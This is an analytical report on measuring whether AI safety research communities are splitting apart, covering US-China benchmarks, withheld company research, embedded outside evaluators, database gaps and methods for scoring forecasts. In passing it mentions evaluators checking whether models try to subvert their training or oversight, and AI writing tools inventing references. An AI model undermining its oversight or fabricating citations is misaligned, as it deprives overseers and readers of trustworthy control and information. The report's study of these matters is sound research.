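Two groups can use the same benchmark for different purposes. Röttger and colleagues note that developers often present TruthfulQA as a test of capability, although it measures a model's tendency to repeat human falsehoods. A safety researcher and a marketing team could both report the score without sharing any concern about risk.

Groups can also draw different conclusions from the same score. Yu and colleagues give the example of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 80.6% of requests involving violence or extremism. Its failure rate was therefore about four times as high for violence. They suggest multiplying each failure rate by how often real users make such requests. On their inputs, failures involving violence would be about 22 times as common as failures involving hate. (Their table implies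 a ratio of more than 160, which doesn't follow from the inputs.) A group that weighted failures this way might see an urgent problem where a group that compared only the failure rates saw a modest gap.

### Chinese and Western safety tests

Chinese researchers have reasons other than rivalry to build their own benchmarks. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) argues that translated English benchmarks can't fully capture Chinese language, culture and regulation. For instance, users can disguise a forbidden request with words that sound alike or with variant characters, which the ChineseSafe benchmark tests for.

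Another reason is that China and Europe have different rules for AI developers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that companies must file a model with the country's internet regulator and meet its standards before launch. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the systemic risks in the EU's code of practice as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A company that sells only in China has little commercial reason to run tests designed for EU rules.

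Separate tests can still address the same question. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 21 authors, all at Chinese institutions, so a coauthorship count would show no foreign contact. But it covers frontier risk, which American and British laboratories also study. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) introduces a test for Chinese teenagers and compares its scope with YouthSafe, an English-language dataset about the same age group. That citation connects research in the two languages, even though the test covers only one.

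Observers disagree about how similar the two countries' safety work is. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* describes a study in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models and reached conclusions much like those of Western researchers. China Media Project replies that the Chinese regulator's standards are "worlds away" from what people in Western companies mean by safety.

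Both can be right, because one describes a research laboratory and the other describes the legal conditions for a launch. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites evidence that the Shanghai laboratory's evaluations are moving closer to American ones, but also reports that Chinese developers have not systematically adopted tests for dangerous capabilities. An overlap score based on research papers could therefore be much higher than one based on company practice.

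Some Chinese benchmarks have also lapsed. In mid-2025, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding checked three of them for ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. SuperCLUE-Safety had last added models in January 2024, and Flames' page had not changed since December 2023. Of the three, only the benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, still had results published every quarter. Its first round in 2024 included questions about seeking power, but its first update of 2025 covered only hallucination, in which a model makes things up. An analyst can identify some participants, such as a DeepSeek model in a late 2024 round, but not how each one did, because CAICT does not publicly match scores to companies.

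Ding suggests that Chinese companies may end up relying on international benchmarks. If they did, overlap in benchmarks would rise partly because Chinese alternatives had fallen out of use, which is not the same as closer exchange.

Governments could also make results comparable without a common test. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai laboratory, has called for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Benchmark overlap would not measure the benefits of such an agreement.

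### Llama in China and Qwen in the United States

Researchers also share the models they study. WIRED counted 106 papers with Chinese authors at NeurIPS 2025 in which Meta's Llama models were a key element, and 63 papers with US authors that featured Alibaba's Qwen models. Both companies have released versions that anyone can download. A laboratory in Shanghai can keep using its copy of Llama after its last American partner has left, so researchers in the two countries can continue to use the same models after they stop writing papers together.

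WIRED's counts don't show that this has happened. They cover a single year, and a paper with both American and Chinese authors counts in both groups. The conference had 141 such joint papers, so all 63 Qwen papers could in principle be among them. A better measure would leave out joint papers and repeat the count each year. Even then, a fall in Chinese use of Llama might only mean that Qwen had become the better model.

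### Which link should weaken first

In a political split between the United States and China, joint projects should weaken first, because they involve two researchers and usually two institutions, any of whom can withdraw. Researchers can read a foreign paper without a partner, so citations of recent work should fall later. Shared tests should last longest, because a laboratory that drops a test can no longer compare new results with its old ones.

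Joint papers appear well after the work on them, but authors can update a reference list until shortly before publication. In the data, citations of recent papers could therefore fall before the number of joint papers does, even if the partnerships ended first.

The other two divisions could also develop differently. Safety and ethics researchers already write few papers together, so a deeper disagreement about what to measure might appear first in their choice of tests. Companies can move their evaluations to private data while their staff still publish with professors. A new law can also change which tests companies run before it affects who writes papers together.

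Existing studies offer only limited evidence about the order in which these links weaken. Roytburg and Miller measured only coauthorship, and Koch and colleagues measured only datasets. Gallo and colleagues measured both collaboration and citation, and found that only collaboration fell relative to chance in some pairs of countries, while only citation did in others. This counts against one fixed order, but it doesn't show which link weakened first when both did, and the study did not include benchmarks.

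A direct test would track joint papers, citations and shared benchmarks every year for many pairs of communities. For each pair, the analyst would note when each measure first stayed 20% below its earlier average for two years. If joint papers usually fell several years before citations and shared benchmarks, a drop in joint papers could serve as a warning that the other two may follow.

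## What the publication record leaves out

Publication data miss much of the contact between researchers, and several of these gaps are growing. If the same share of contact were missing every year, the measured level of separation would be wrong but the trend could still be right. A growing gap can distort the trend too, by falsely suggesting fragmentation or hiding it.

### What companies publish and what they hold back

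John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, and his colleagues looked for papers from all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), an article by the journalist 许 (2026), reports the results. More than half of the companies had never led a paper, which means publishing one with an employee as first or corresponding author. The 317 companies together led about one in 1,000 of the AI papers published in 2025. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, eight had published five or more papers that met this test.

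The study understates how much companies publish. It didn't count blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce results, or joint papers led by a university researcher. It also covers only private companies, which leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta.

Broader counts show a milder decline. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020 and has since dropped by 14%, which would put it at roughly 9.5%. Neither decline proves that companies withheld more, because their share also falls when universities publish more.

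There is more direct evidence of withholding. The *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their largest systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

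Companies may also keep whole models to themselves. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports what researchers expected companies to do with models that can carry out AI research. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected the models to stay internal, and only 20% expected a public release. Safety experiments on such models could easily stay internal too.

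The publication record probably leaves out more work on some topics than on others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before release. But a commenter in *On closed door AI safety research*, a LessWrong discussion, thinks that much of the companies' safety work is on scalable oversight, supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. The commenter doubts that companies want to publish this work by default, because it also helps make models more capable. This is one person's guess, but if it is right, even a company that publishes many safety papers may be leaving out much of its safety work.

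### When secrecy looks like a split

Suppose a company's researchers complete 100 projects a year, 40 of them with university researchers, and universities complete another 300 on their own. In the first column below, every project becomes a paper. In the other three, the company does the same work but publishes only 25 papers.

| | Publishes everything | Cuts evenly | Withholds mostly joint work | Withholds mostly in-house work |
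|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-only papers | 60 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Joint papers | 40 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| University-only papers | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Expected joint papers | 85 | 24 | 23 | 25 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

*The expected number is papers with company authors × papers with university authors ÷ all papers.*

The number of joint papers falls in all three cases, but the ratio barely changes if the company withholds joint and in-house work evenly. It falls by more than half if the company withholds mostly joint projects, perhaps because they used an unreleased model. The company then looks like a community that has split off and has no outside contact, despite 35 joint projects. If the company withholds mostly in-house work, while professors insist on publishing their joint projects, the two sides appear to be growing closer.

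Outsiders can't tell which of these patterns is typical, so an analyst should always report a company's total output alongside its joint papers. A fall in joint papers is better evidence of separation if total output holds steady. If both collapse, secrecy is at least as good an explanation. Including reports from companies' own websites would recover some of the missing work. Citations are another check, because other researchers can keep citing a company that publishes less. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* found that AI researchers' engagement with industry-funded work grew after 2020 even as that work's share of papers fell.

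### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. It cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

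METR's work on Anthropic shows how much contact a coauthorship network can miss. On 5 November METR posted two reports on its own website. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the company's report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two organisations had studied the same confidential evidence and partly disagreed about it. A coauthorship network would show no link between them, because METR is the only listed author of both reports.

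OpenAI then reached agreements with four organisations, including METR, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. The company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions three earlier projects with OpenAI. It links to a preprint for one and to ordinary web pages for the other two, so a network built from preprints could miss those two.

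An agreement doesn't guarantee a full exchange. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September. An analyst who treated every agreement as a strong link would overstate how much contact there is.

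The terms also affect what reaches the public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knows decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by new ones (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The negotiators also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also stop evaluators from carrying methods between companies the way bridge authors do.

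A separate list of these agreements would partly fill this gap. It would record their dates, the number of staff, the access they had and any redactions they disclosed. Such a list could be more up to date than the published papers. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appeared on 13 November, before its six-week assessment had produced any results. But most of the agreements are only weeks old, so there is no trend to measure yet.

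### Professors who join companies

Frazier (September 2026) warned in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that AI companies were drawing professors and students away from universities. These moves can make publication data overstate or understate how closely the two sectors work together. Suppose a professor writes four papers a year with former students and then takes a job at a company. If they keep writing together, those papers now count as company–university collaborations, so the two sectors seem to be growing closer. If the company later stops the professor from publishing, all four collaborations disappear from the data, even if the professor still talks to the former students every week.

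An analyst can separate out the effect of job changes by calculating the measure twice, once with each author's current employer and once with their employer at the start of the period. Public CVs would show who has moved. They would also show a kind of contact that papers don't record, since people take their knowledge and friendships with them.

### Work that appears only in Chinese

The Emerging Technology Observatory leaves out papers that are available only in China-based journals and bases its safety counts on papers with English titles and abstracts. These omissions understate the distance between China and the United States when it is measured by the ratio of observed to expected joint papers.

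In the first year of the invented US–China example, 200 of the 10,000 papers were joint, against an expected 400, which gave a ratio of 0.50. The database was missing 500 papers that Chinese researchers wrote in Chinese without US coauthors. Including them raises the expected number to 571 and lowers the ratio to 0.35, so the two countries were further apart than the database indicated.

A change in where Chinese researchers publish would be even more misleading. If they moved 500 of their 1,000 visible papers to domestic journals that the database doesn't cover, and all 200 joint papers stayed visible, the ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.95, which would look like near-perfect mixing.

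Chinese researchers now have a reason to make such a move. After the dispute over sanctions at NeurIPS in March 2026, the China Association for Science and Technology decided not to count papers at that year's conference as achievements when it assesses scientists. The Wire China reported that the association and other national bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. At NeurIPS itself the bias would run the other way, because joint papers there would fall if Chinese researchers stayed away, even if the same teams published elsewhere.

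Gallo and colleagues' null model and the ratio R avoid most of the problem because both use only international papers. An analyst can also pool several conferences and search a Chinese database such as CNKI for a sample of safety papers. The sample would also help with citations, because Chinese-language papers may cite American work and English-language databases never record those citations.

### Forum posts and fellowship projects

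AI safety researchers publish some of their work as posts on LessWrong and similar forums. The Emerging Technology Observatory's data come from articles, preprints and conference papers, so these posts are missing. For example, Thieser's study of 200 safety papers is a LessWrong post, so it would not appear in a network like the one it describes.

Company employees, students and independent researchers argue with one another in forum comments, so leaving forums out makes companies and universities look further apart. It probably makes safety and ethics look closer together, because most of the missing links are between safety researchers, and adding them would raise homophily.

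Some fellowship projects are missing from the publication record because they end as forum posts. Others become papers on which the fellow lists only the fellowship programme as an affiliation. An analyst who keeps only companies and universities would then lose the link between the fellow and a mentor at a company. The programmes' own project lists would restore many of these links. Forum comments need a separate network from co-authorship, because replying to a stranger's post takes far less commitment than writing a paper together.

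### Missing and mistaken affiliations in OpenAlex

More than 60% of OpenAlex records lack some or all of their institutional information, according to research cited in the review *OpenAlex*. The rate for recent AI safety papers may be quite different, since the database also holds books, theses and old articles. The rate also varies a great deal between groups of papers. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) checked 30 African publications that were in OpenAlex but not in the commercial databases used for comparison, and found that 80% had no assigned institution. Because the sample was small, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

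Joint papers are more likely to be missed than domestic ones because identifying them requires two correct affiliations. If 500 papers each have one American and one Chinese author, and 30% of affiliations are missing at random, the database would identify about 245 of them as joint (0.7 × 0.7 × 500). If OpenAlex then filled in gaps until only 10% were missing, it would identify about 405. The number of joint papers would appear to have grown by 65%, although only the records had changed.

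The ratio of observed to expected papers is safer, because missing affiliations also lower each country's count. In this simple case the errors cancel out, as long as the total still includes papers with no known country. They don't cancel if one country's records are worse for joint papers than for domestic ones.

Wrong affiliations can make publication data show contact that never happened. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compared OpenAlex's company labels with the affiliations printed on papers. On average, 9% of the papers labeled with a company didn't name it in their text, and for Uber it was 22%. These are upper limits on the error rate, since some of those labels were still right. The study also found that OpenAlex recorded the Chinese company SenseTime as "Group Sense", and linked AlexNet, a famous 2012 paper on image recognition, to OpenAI. OpenAI did not exist in 2012, but one of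 the paper's authors worked there when a journal republished it in 2017.

Researchers with two jobs are especially hard to track. *The prevalence and impact of university affiliation discrepancies* (2021), which compared four other databases, found that a missing second affiliation was one of four main kinds of error. If a professor also works part-time at a company, omitting the company hides a direct link between the sectors. Profiles can also include wrong affiliations. OpenAlex listed 8 institutions where one of the *OpenAlex* review's authors had never worked, and 11 for another.

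Checking OpenAlex against a second database is only partly helpful. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) looked up some of the papers on which OpenAlex and Scopus disagreed and found errors in both databases. It also found that OpenAlex's search results list only the first 100 authors of a paper, so some contributors to large consensus documents are missing from them.

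The papers are the best source for author affiliations. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took affiliations from conference PDFs and found that the share of papers with both company and university authors was flat from 2010 to 2017 and then rose until about 2021. An analyst can do the same for a few hundred safety papers, sampled separately by country and period, and use the results to correct the OpenAlex counts.

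### Researchers who avoid visible ties

A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that he is very careful about contact with Chinese colleagues because he fears unwanted scrutiny, even though his research is public. If such caution ends a collaboration, the lack of joint papers correctly indicates decoupling. But two researchers might keep exchanging ideas and publish separately, or one might help with a paper and decline to be named, and publication data would then miss their collaboration. The interviews are evidence of caution, but they don't show how often researchers hide joint work.

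Publication data miss contact that researchers would rather not publicise, which would make research communities look more separate than they are. This error would probably grow as political tension rose, which is when people are most likely to look for decoupling. Confidential surveys are the best check, because researchers can report this contact without making it public. Citations of very recent papers are a weaker check, because people can read each other's work without talking.

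### AI-written papers and false references

AI tools make papers quicker to write, but they sometimes invent references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. By August 2025, the share of references with no matching publication was 0.39 percentage points above its pre-ChatGPT level on arXiv, the main preprint site for computer science, and 1.91 points above it on SSRN, which hosts social science and law. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 false references in 2025.

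Later figures suggest that fabricated references are becoming more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites an audit in *The Lancet* that found them in one of every 458 biomedical papers in 2025 and one of every 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 false references at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, in 2025 and 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found such references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, so restricting a corpus to peer-reviewed papers doesn't remove them.

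The direct effect of false references on citation measures is still small. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist usually matches nothing in a database and drops out. In the invented example of communities A and B, 1,000 of A's 10,000 references went to B, a ratio of 0.36 after adjusting for the papers' age. At arXiv's rate, 39 of the 10,000 would be false. Even if software wrongly matched all 39 to B's papers, the ratio would rise only to 0.37. At SSRN's rate it could reach 0.43, so the error could matter for ethics researchers who publish there.

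Real references that AI tools recommend may have a larger effect. Zhao and colleagues found that false references tend to credit authors who are already prominent, and found suggestive evidence that the real references in the same papers do too. If researchers in two communities ask similar tools what to cite, both may end up citing the same prominent authors, and citations between the communities could rise without any closer contact. An analyst can test for this by leaving out the most-cited 1% of papers and checking whether the citing researchers used the work they cite.

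Growth in the number of papers could do more damage to coauthorship measures. On arXiv, authors who cited non-existent work had published far less than comparable authors before 2023, but their output relative to those authors had almost doubled by 2025. Small teams also had much higher rates of false references than large ones. If AI tools mainly add papers by one or two people, those papers add few links between countries or communities.

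In the second year of the invented US–China example, 400 joint papers gave a ratio of 0.27. If AI tools raise the American, Chinese and worldwide totals by a quarter while the number of joint papers stays the same, the expected number rises from 1,500 to 1,875 and the ratio falls to 0.21. That looks like decoupling, although no partnership has ended. Analysts could detect much of the error by calculating the ratio separately for each team size, or by following a fixed group of researchers who were already publishing before 2023.

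### Each gap, its bias and a check

| Gap | Likely bias | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Companies withhold papers | Fewer joint papers; the ratio can move either way | Track companies' total output; add reports from their websites |
| Evaluators work inside companies | Overstates separation | List agreements, access and redactions |
| Professors join companies | Sectors look closer at first, then further apart if the professor stops publishing | Repeat with each author's earlier employer |
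| Work appears only in Chinese | Understates separation in the ratio; can hide citations | Use only international papers; sample a Chinese database |
| Forum posts and fellowship projects are missing | Overstates company–university separation; probably understates safety–ethics separation | Use programmes' project lists; map forum comments separately |
| Affiliations are missing | Fewer joint papers; better records can look like growing contact | Read affiliations on a sample of papers |
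| Affiliations are wrong | Can create false links or hide real ones | Check the most influential papers and authors by hand |
| Researchers avoid visible ties | Overstates separation, probably more in tense years | Run confidential surveys; follow citations of recent work |
| AI tools add papers by small teams | Overstates separation and can imitate fragmentation | Compare teams of equal size; follow a fixed group of authors |
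| AI tools choose or invent references | Small direct error; may overstate exchange through famous papers | Verify references; leave out the most-cited papers |

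## Turning a measure into a forecast and scoring it

Even a measure corrected for these gaps describes only the past. To forecast from it, an analyst has to state in advance what would count as a split, then score the forecast against what happens. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, sets a useful standard in its *Anticipatory Intelligence* programmes. Researchers forecast well-defined events (who, what, when, where and how), and IARPA compares the forecasts with what happened and records lead time, accuracy, false positives and false negatives.

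### Writing a question that can fail

Small differences in definition can decide whether a forecast comes true. CSET counted 50,076 research clusters that had grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years, but forecast "extreme growth" of at least 8% for only 4,187. The count used simple average growth, while the forecasts used a stricter measure, growth in a cluster's share of all papers, measured from its best year. Anyone who checked the forecasts against simple average growth would probably count far more of them as correct than CSET's definition allows.

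The event being forecast also has to be defined separately from the warning signal. If an analyst warns of a split when joint papers fall below half the expected level, and defines a split as joint papers staying below half, the warning comes true whenever joint papers simply remain at their current level.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* describes a measure used for a question on Foretell, a public forecasting site. The measure, companies' AI publications divided by their job postings, had been falling. A forecaster could predict its next value correctly without knowing whether the companies had changed their research or were publishing less of it.

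Here is a full example for decoupling, in which the signal comes from joint papers and the event from citations.

On 15 January 2027, we will calculate R, which compares US–China joint safety papers with both countries' links to Britain and Germany. We will issue a warning if R for 2024–2025 is at least 20% lower than R for 2021–2022. The forecast question is whether two citation ratios will both be at least 30% below their 2022–2024 averages in 2028 and again in 2029. To calculate the ratios, on 1 July 2031 we will download all OpenAlex papers that ETO's add-on marks as AI safety research and form two groups, one of papers with authors in the United States but not mainland China and one of papers with authors in mainland China but not the United States. For each year, we will count each group's references to the other group's papers from the previous three years and divide by the number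 expected if authors chose at random among all safety papers from those three years. The question is void if a hand check of 400 papers from each period shows that the share with missing or wrong affiliations has changed by more than 10 percentage points.

A "yes" counts as a split. The download date leaves 18 months for the databases to add papers from 2029. All the years come from one download, so a database revision between downloads can't be mistaken for a split.

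The signal's 20% threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed declines. With the invented paper counts used earlier to illustrate R, pooled over two years, chance alone would produce a fall of that size about 12% of the time. A 30% threshold would cut this to about 3%, but the analyst would miss some real declines.

The signal and the event are still measured from the same database. If Chinese researchers moved their best work to journals that OpenAlex doesn't cover, recorded citations could fall even though American researchers were still reading that work. A confidential survey of researchers would be a more independent test of whether a split had happened, but someone would have to run the first round now to provide a baseline.

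### Hits, misses and false alarms

A warning followed by a split is a *hit*, a split without a warning is a *miss*, and a warning without a split is a *false alarm*. Asking about one pair of communities gives only one of these outcomes (or none, if there is neither a warning nor a split), so testing the method requires asking the same question about many pairs.

Lead time should run from the day the analyst could have issued the warning. In the example, the signal uses papers up to the end of 2025, two years before the first event year begins. But the analyst issues the warning in January 2027, so people would have only one year to act.

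Now suppose that 5% of pairs split within three years, that the signal flags 70% of the pairs that split, and that it wrongly flags 15% of those that don't. These figures are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for research communities. Among 2,000 pairs, the results would be:

| | Split | No split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 70 | 285 | 355 |
| No warning | 30 | 1,615 | 1,645 |
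| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Only 70 of the 355 warnings are right, or about 20%. In general,

share of warnings that are right = b × h ÷ [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

where b is the base rate, h the share of splits flagged, and f the share of other pairs wrongly flagged. Changing one input at a time shows which matters most:

| Base rate | Splits flagged | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
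| 5% | 70% | 15% | 20% |
| 1% | 70% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 70% | 15% | 54% |
| 5% | 100% | 15% | 26% |
| 5% | 70% | 5% | 42% |
| 5% | 70% | 1% | 79% |

Catching every split would raise the share of warnings that are right only from 20% to 26%, because the false alarms would remain. Cutting the false alarm rate from 15% to 5% would more than double that share. An analyst could try to do this by warning only when two signals agree. If each signal had the original error rates and their errors were independent, 53% of joint warnings would be right, but the pair would catch only 49% of splits. Two signals from the same database would do worse, since the same incorrect affiliation data could trigger both.

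A warning that is right 20% of the time can still be useful. It raises the estimated chance of a split from 5% to 20%, while the absence of a warning lowers it to about 2%. If a $50,000 workshop would prevent the damage from a split, it is worth holding at a 20% chance of a split when that damage exceeds $250,000.

### Scoring probabilities

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of forecasts that give a probability:

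Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a split a 20% chance scores 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. The next table shows the scores for four ways of forecasting the 2,000 pairs.

| Forecast | Brier score |
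|---|---|
| 100% after a warning, 0% otherwise | 0.158 |
| 0% for every pair | 0.050 |
| 5% for every pair | 0.048 |
| 20% after a warning, 2% otherwise | 0.043 |

Treating every warning as certain scores three times worse than ignoring the data and always predicting no split. Even the best use of the signal improves on a constant 5% forecast by only about a tenth. A low Brier score for a rare event therefore means little until one compares it with the score from the base rate alone.

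Human forecasters may know things that no publication measure contains, such as that a university is about to close a joint laboratory. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) cites evidence that technology forecasts have generally done better when they combined quantitative analysis with human judgement. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* programme combined them by generating questions from indicators in papers and patents, and ran a public tournament on hundreds of real events. An analyst could post the decoupling question on a similar forecasting site and check whether the crowd's forecasts are more accurate than those based on R.

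### What forecasters have achieved with growth

The best record of forecasting from publications is in predicting which research topics will grow. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* was based on the hypothesis that new technologies leave traces in papers and patents before they are widely known. Between 2011 and 2017 it funded several teams to find those traces automatically. *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026) reports that none of the teams fully met the programme's accuracy requirements.

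Part of the difficulty was deciding how to keep score. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, recall that changes in small counts swamped the growth rates and that information from the future leaked into the data used to train the systems. (Murdick was FUSE's first manager.) After consulting likely users, the programme borrowed a benchmark from storm forecasting, the *Critical Success Index*:

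index = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

Forecasters who predict major storms three days ahead are right about one time in three and miss about half the storms. For every hit they have two false alarms and one miss, so the index is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%.

Klavans and colleagues tried to reach 25% for research three years ahead. They grouped tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 communities by their citations. A community's growth was exceptional if its share of the world's papers rose by more than 8% a year from its peak. They ranked communities by a score with four ingredients, each measured in standard deviations from the average:

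score = 0.473 × youth of papers + 0.292 × closeness to peak + 0.113 × papers in leading journals + 0.100 × shift towards newer references

In computing, 172 of 3,261 communities grew exceptionally between 2014 and 2017. Klavans and colleagues' method flagged 258 communities, including 111 of these, for an index of 35%. Eight of its ten highest-ranked computing communities grew exceptionally, including research on the internet of things, whose share of papers rose 55% a year. The method met the benchmark in six of nine broad fields.

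These results somewhat overstate how well the method would forecast. Klavans and colleagues set the number of flags at 1.5 times the number of communities that later grew, which a real forecaster couldn't know. They also estimated the four weights from forecasts made in 2013 and 2014, so the computing result, which comes from 2014, isn't an independent test. This second problem is probably minor, because there are only four weights and more than 160,000 observations.

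Boyack and Klavans tested 81 indicators on 20,747 clusters, forecasting three and four years ahead from 2016 (*Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"*, 2022). Murdick and Klavans report that this work met the 25% benchmark in most fields, and that the largest gains came from better maps of the communities, not from better indicators. Anyone hoping to forecast splits might therefore do well to improve the corpus before inventing new measures.

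CSET applied the 2020 method to its own clusters, with weaker results. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, tested the method on three past periods and found an average index of 17%. They attribute the weaker results to their data, which combined four databases and had sparser citation links. For AI clusters the average was 19%, but it ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because random variation in the clustering changed which clusters counted as AI.

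| Forecast | Warnings that are right | Events flagged | Critical Success Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major storms, three days ahead | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| Growth in computing (Klavans and colleagues) | 43% | 65% | 35% |
| Growth in law, politics, economics and management (Klavans and colleagues) | 20% | 30% | 13% |
| Growth in all CSET clusters (Rahkovsky and colleagues) | – | – | 17% |
| Growth in CSET's AI clusters (Rahkovsky and colleagues) | – | – | 19% |
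| Invented warning of a split | 20% | 70% | 18% |

*The indexes for the two fields in Klavans and colleagues' study follow from their other figures.*

### Did the 161 AI clusters grow?

Rahkovsky and colleagues also predicted that 161 of 600 AI clusters would have extreme growth between May 2020 and May 2023. That period ended more than three years ago, but CSET does not appear to have published the outcome.

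If the method flagged about as many AI clusters as went on to grow, an index of 19% implies that it was right roughly 32% of the time, or for about 51 of the 161. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that the model was right only about 10% of the time in use, which would mean roughly 16 of the 161, though that figure covers all subjects, not just AI.

A model that is right 10% of the time may have almost no skill. ETO mentions that fewer than 9% of clusters in its newer data had extreme growth. If the true share was close to 9%, picking clusters at random would have worked nearly as well. If it was closer to the 4% that Klavans and colleagues' figures imply for communities with at least 20 papers, the model was right more than twice as often as random picks would have been.

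Checking the 161 properly would require the original lists of papers, because CSET has since rebuilt its clusters. An analyst with those lists could assign each later paper to the old cluster it cites most, count papers up to May 2023, and apply the original definition of extreme growth.

ETO has replaced the old model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, including its age and how many countries collaborate in it. ETO reports large gains in predictive power on the fifth of the clusters it kept out of training. But those clusters came from the same forecast years as the rest, 2015 to 2022, so the test doesn't show how well the model predicts later years. The model's forecasts from the July 2026 data cover 2026 to 2028, and nobody can score them before 2029.

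### Why growth is easier to forecast than a split

Growth in research communities tends to continue. Of the communities that Klavans and colleagues found to be at their peak in 2013, 18% went on to grow exceptionally. Of the 13,150 that were more than five years past their peak, only four did. A forecaster can therefore do well by assuming that young, rising topics will keep rising. But assuming that trends continue fails to predict a split between two communities that have worked together steadily until something drives them apart. The assumption works better once they have started to separate, but the warning then comes late.

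Growth forecasters also have far more cases to learn from. Klavans and colleagues could check more than a million forecasts, while AI safety has three main divisions and few years of data. If 5% of pairs of communities split, an analyst would need about 400 pairs to observe 20 splits. Most of those pairs would have to come from other fields, where scientists may separate for different reasons.

The indicators are also poorly suited to forecasting a split. The four in the 2020 score describe a single community, while a split is a change in the relationship between two. Klavans and colleagues acknowledge that they had no indicators of why researchers leave a community. Murdick and Klavans' 2026 model uses the rate at which authors leave, but it predicts how often a community's papers will be cited. Researchers could test whether departures by bridge authors predict a fall in joint papers.

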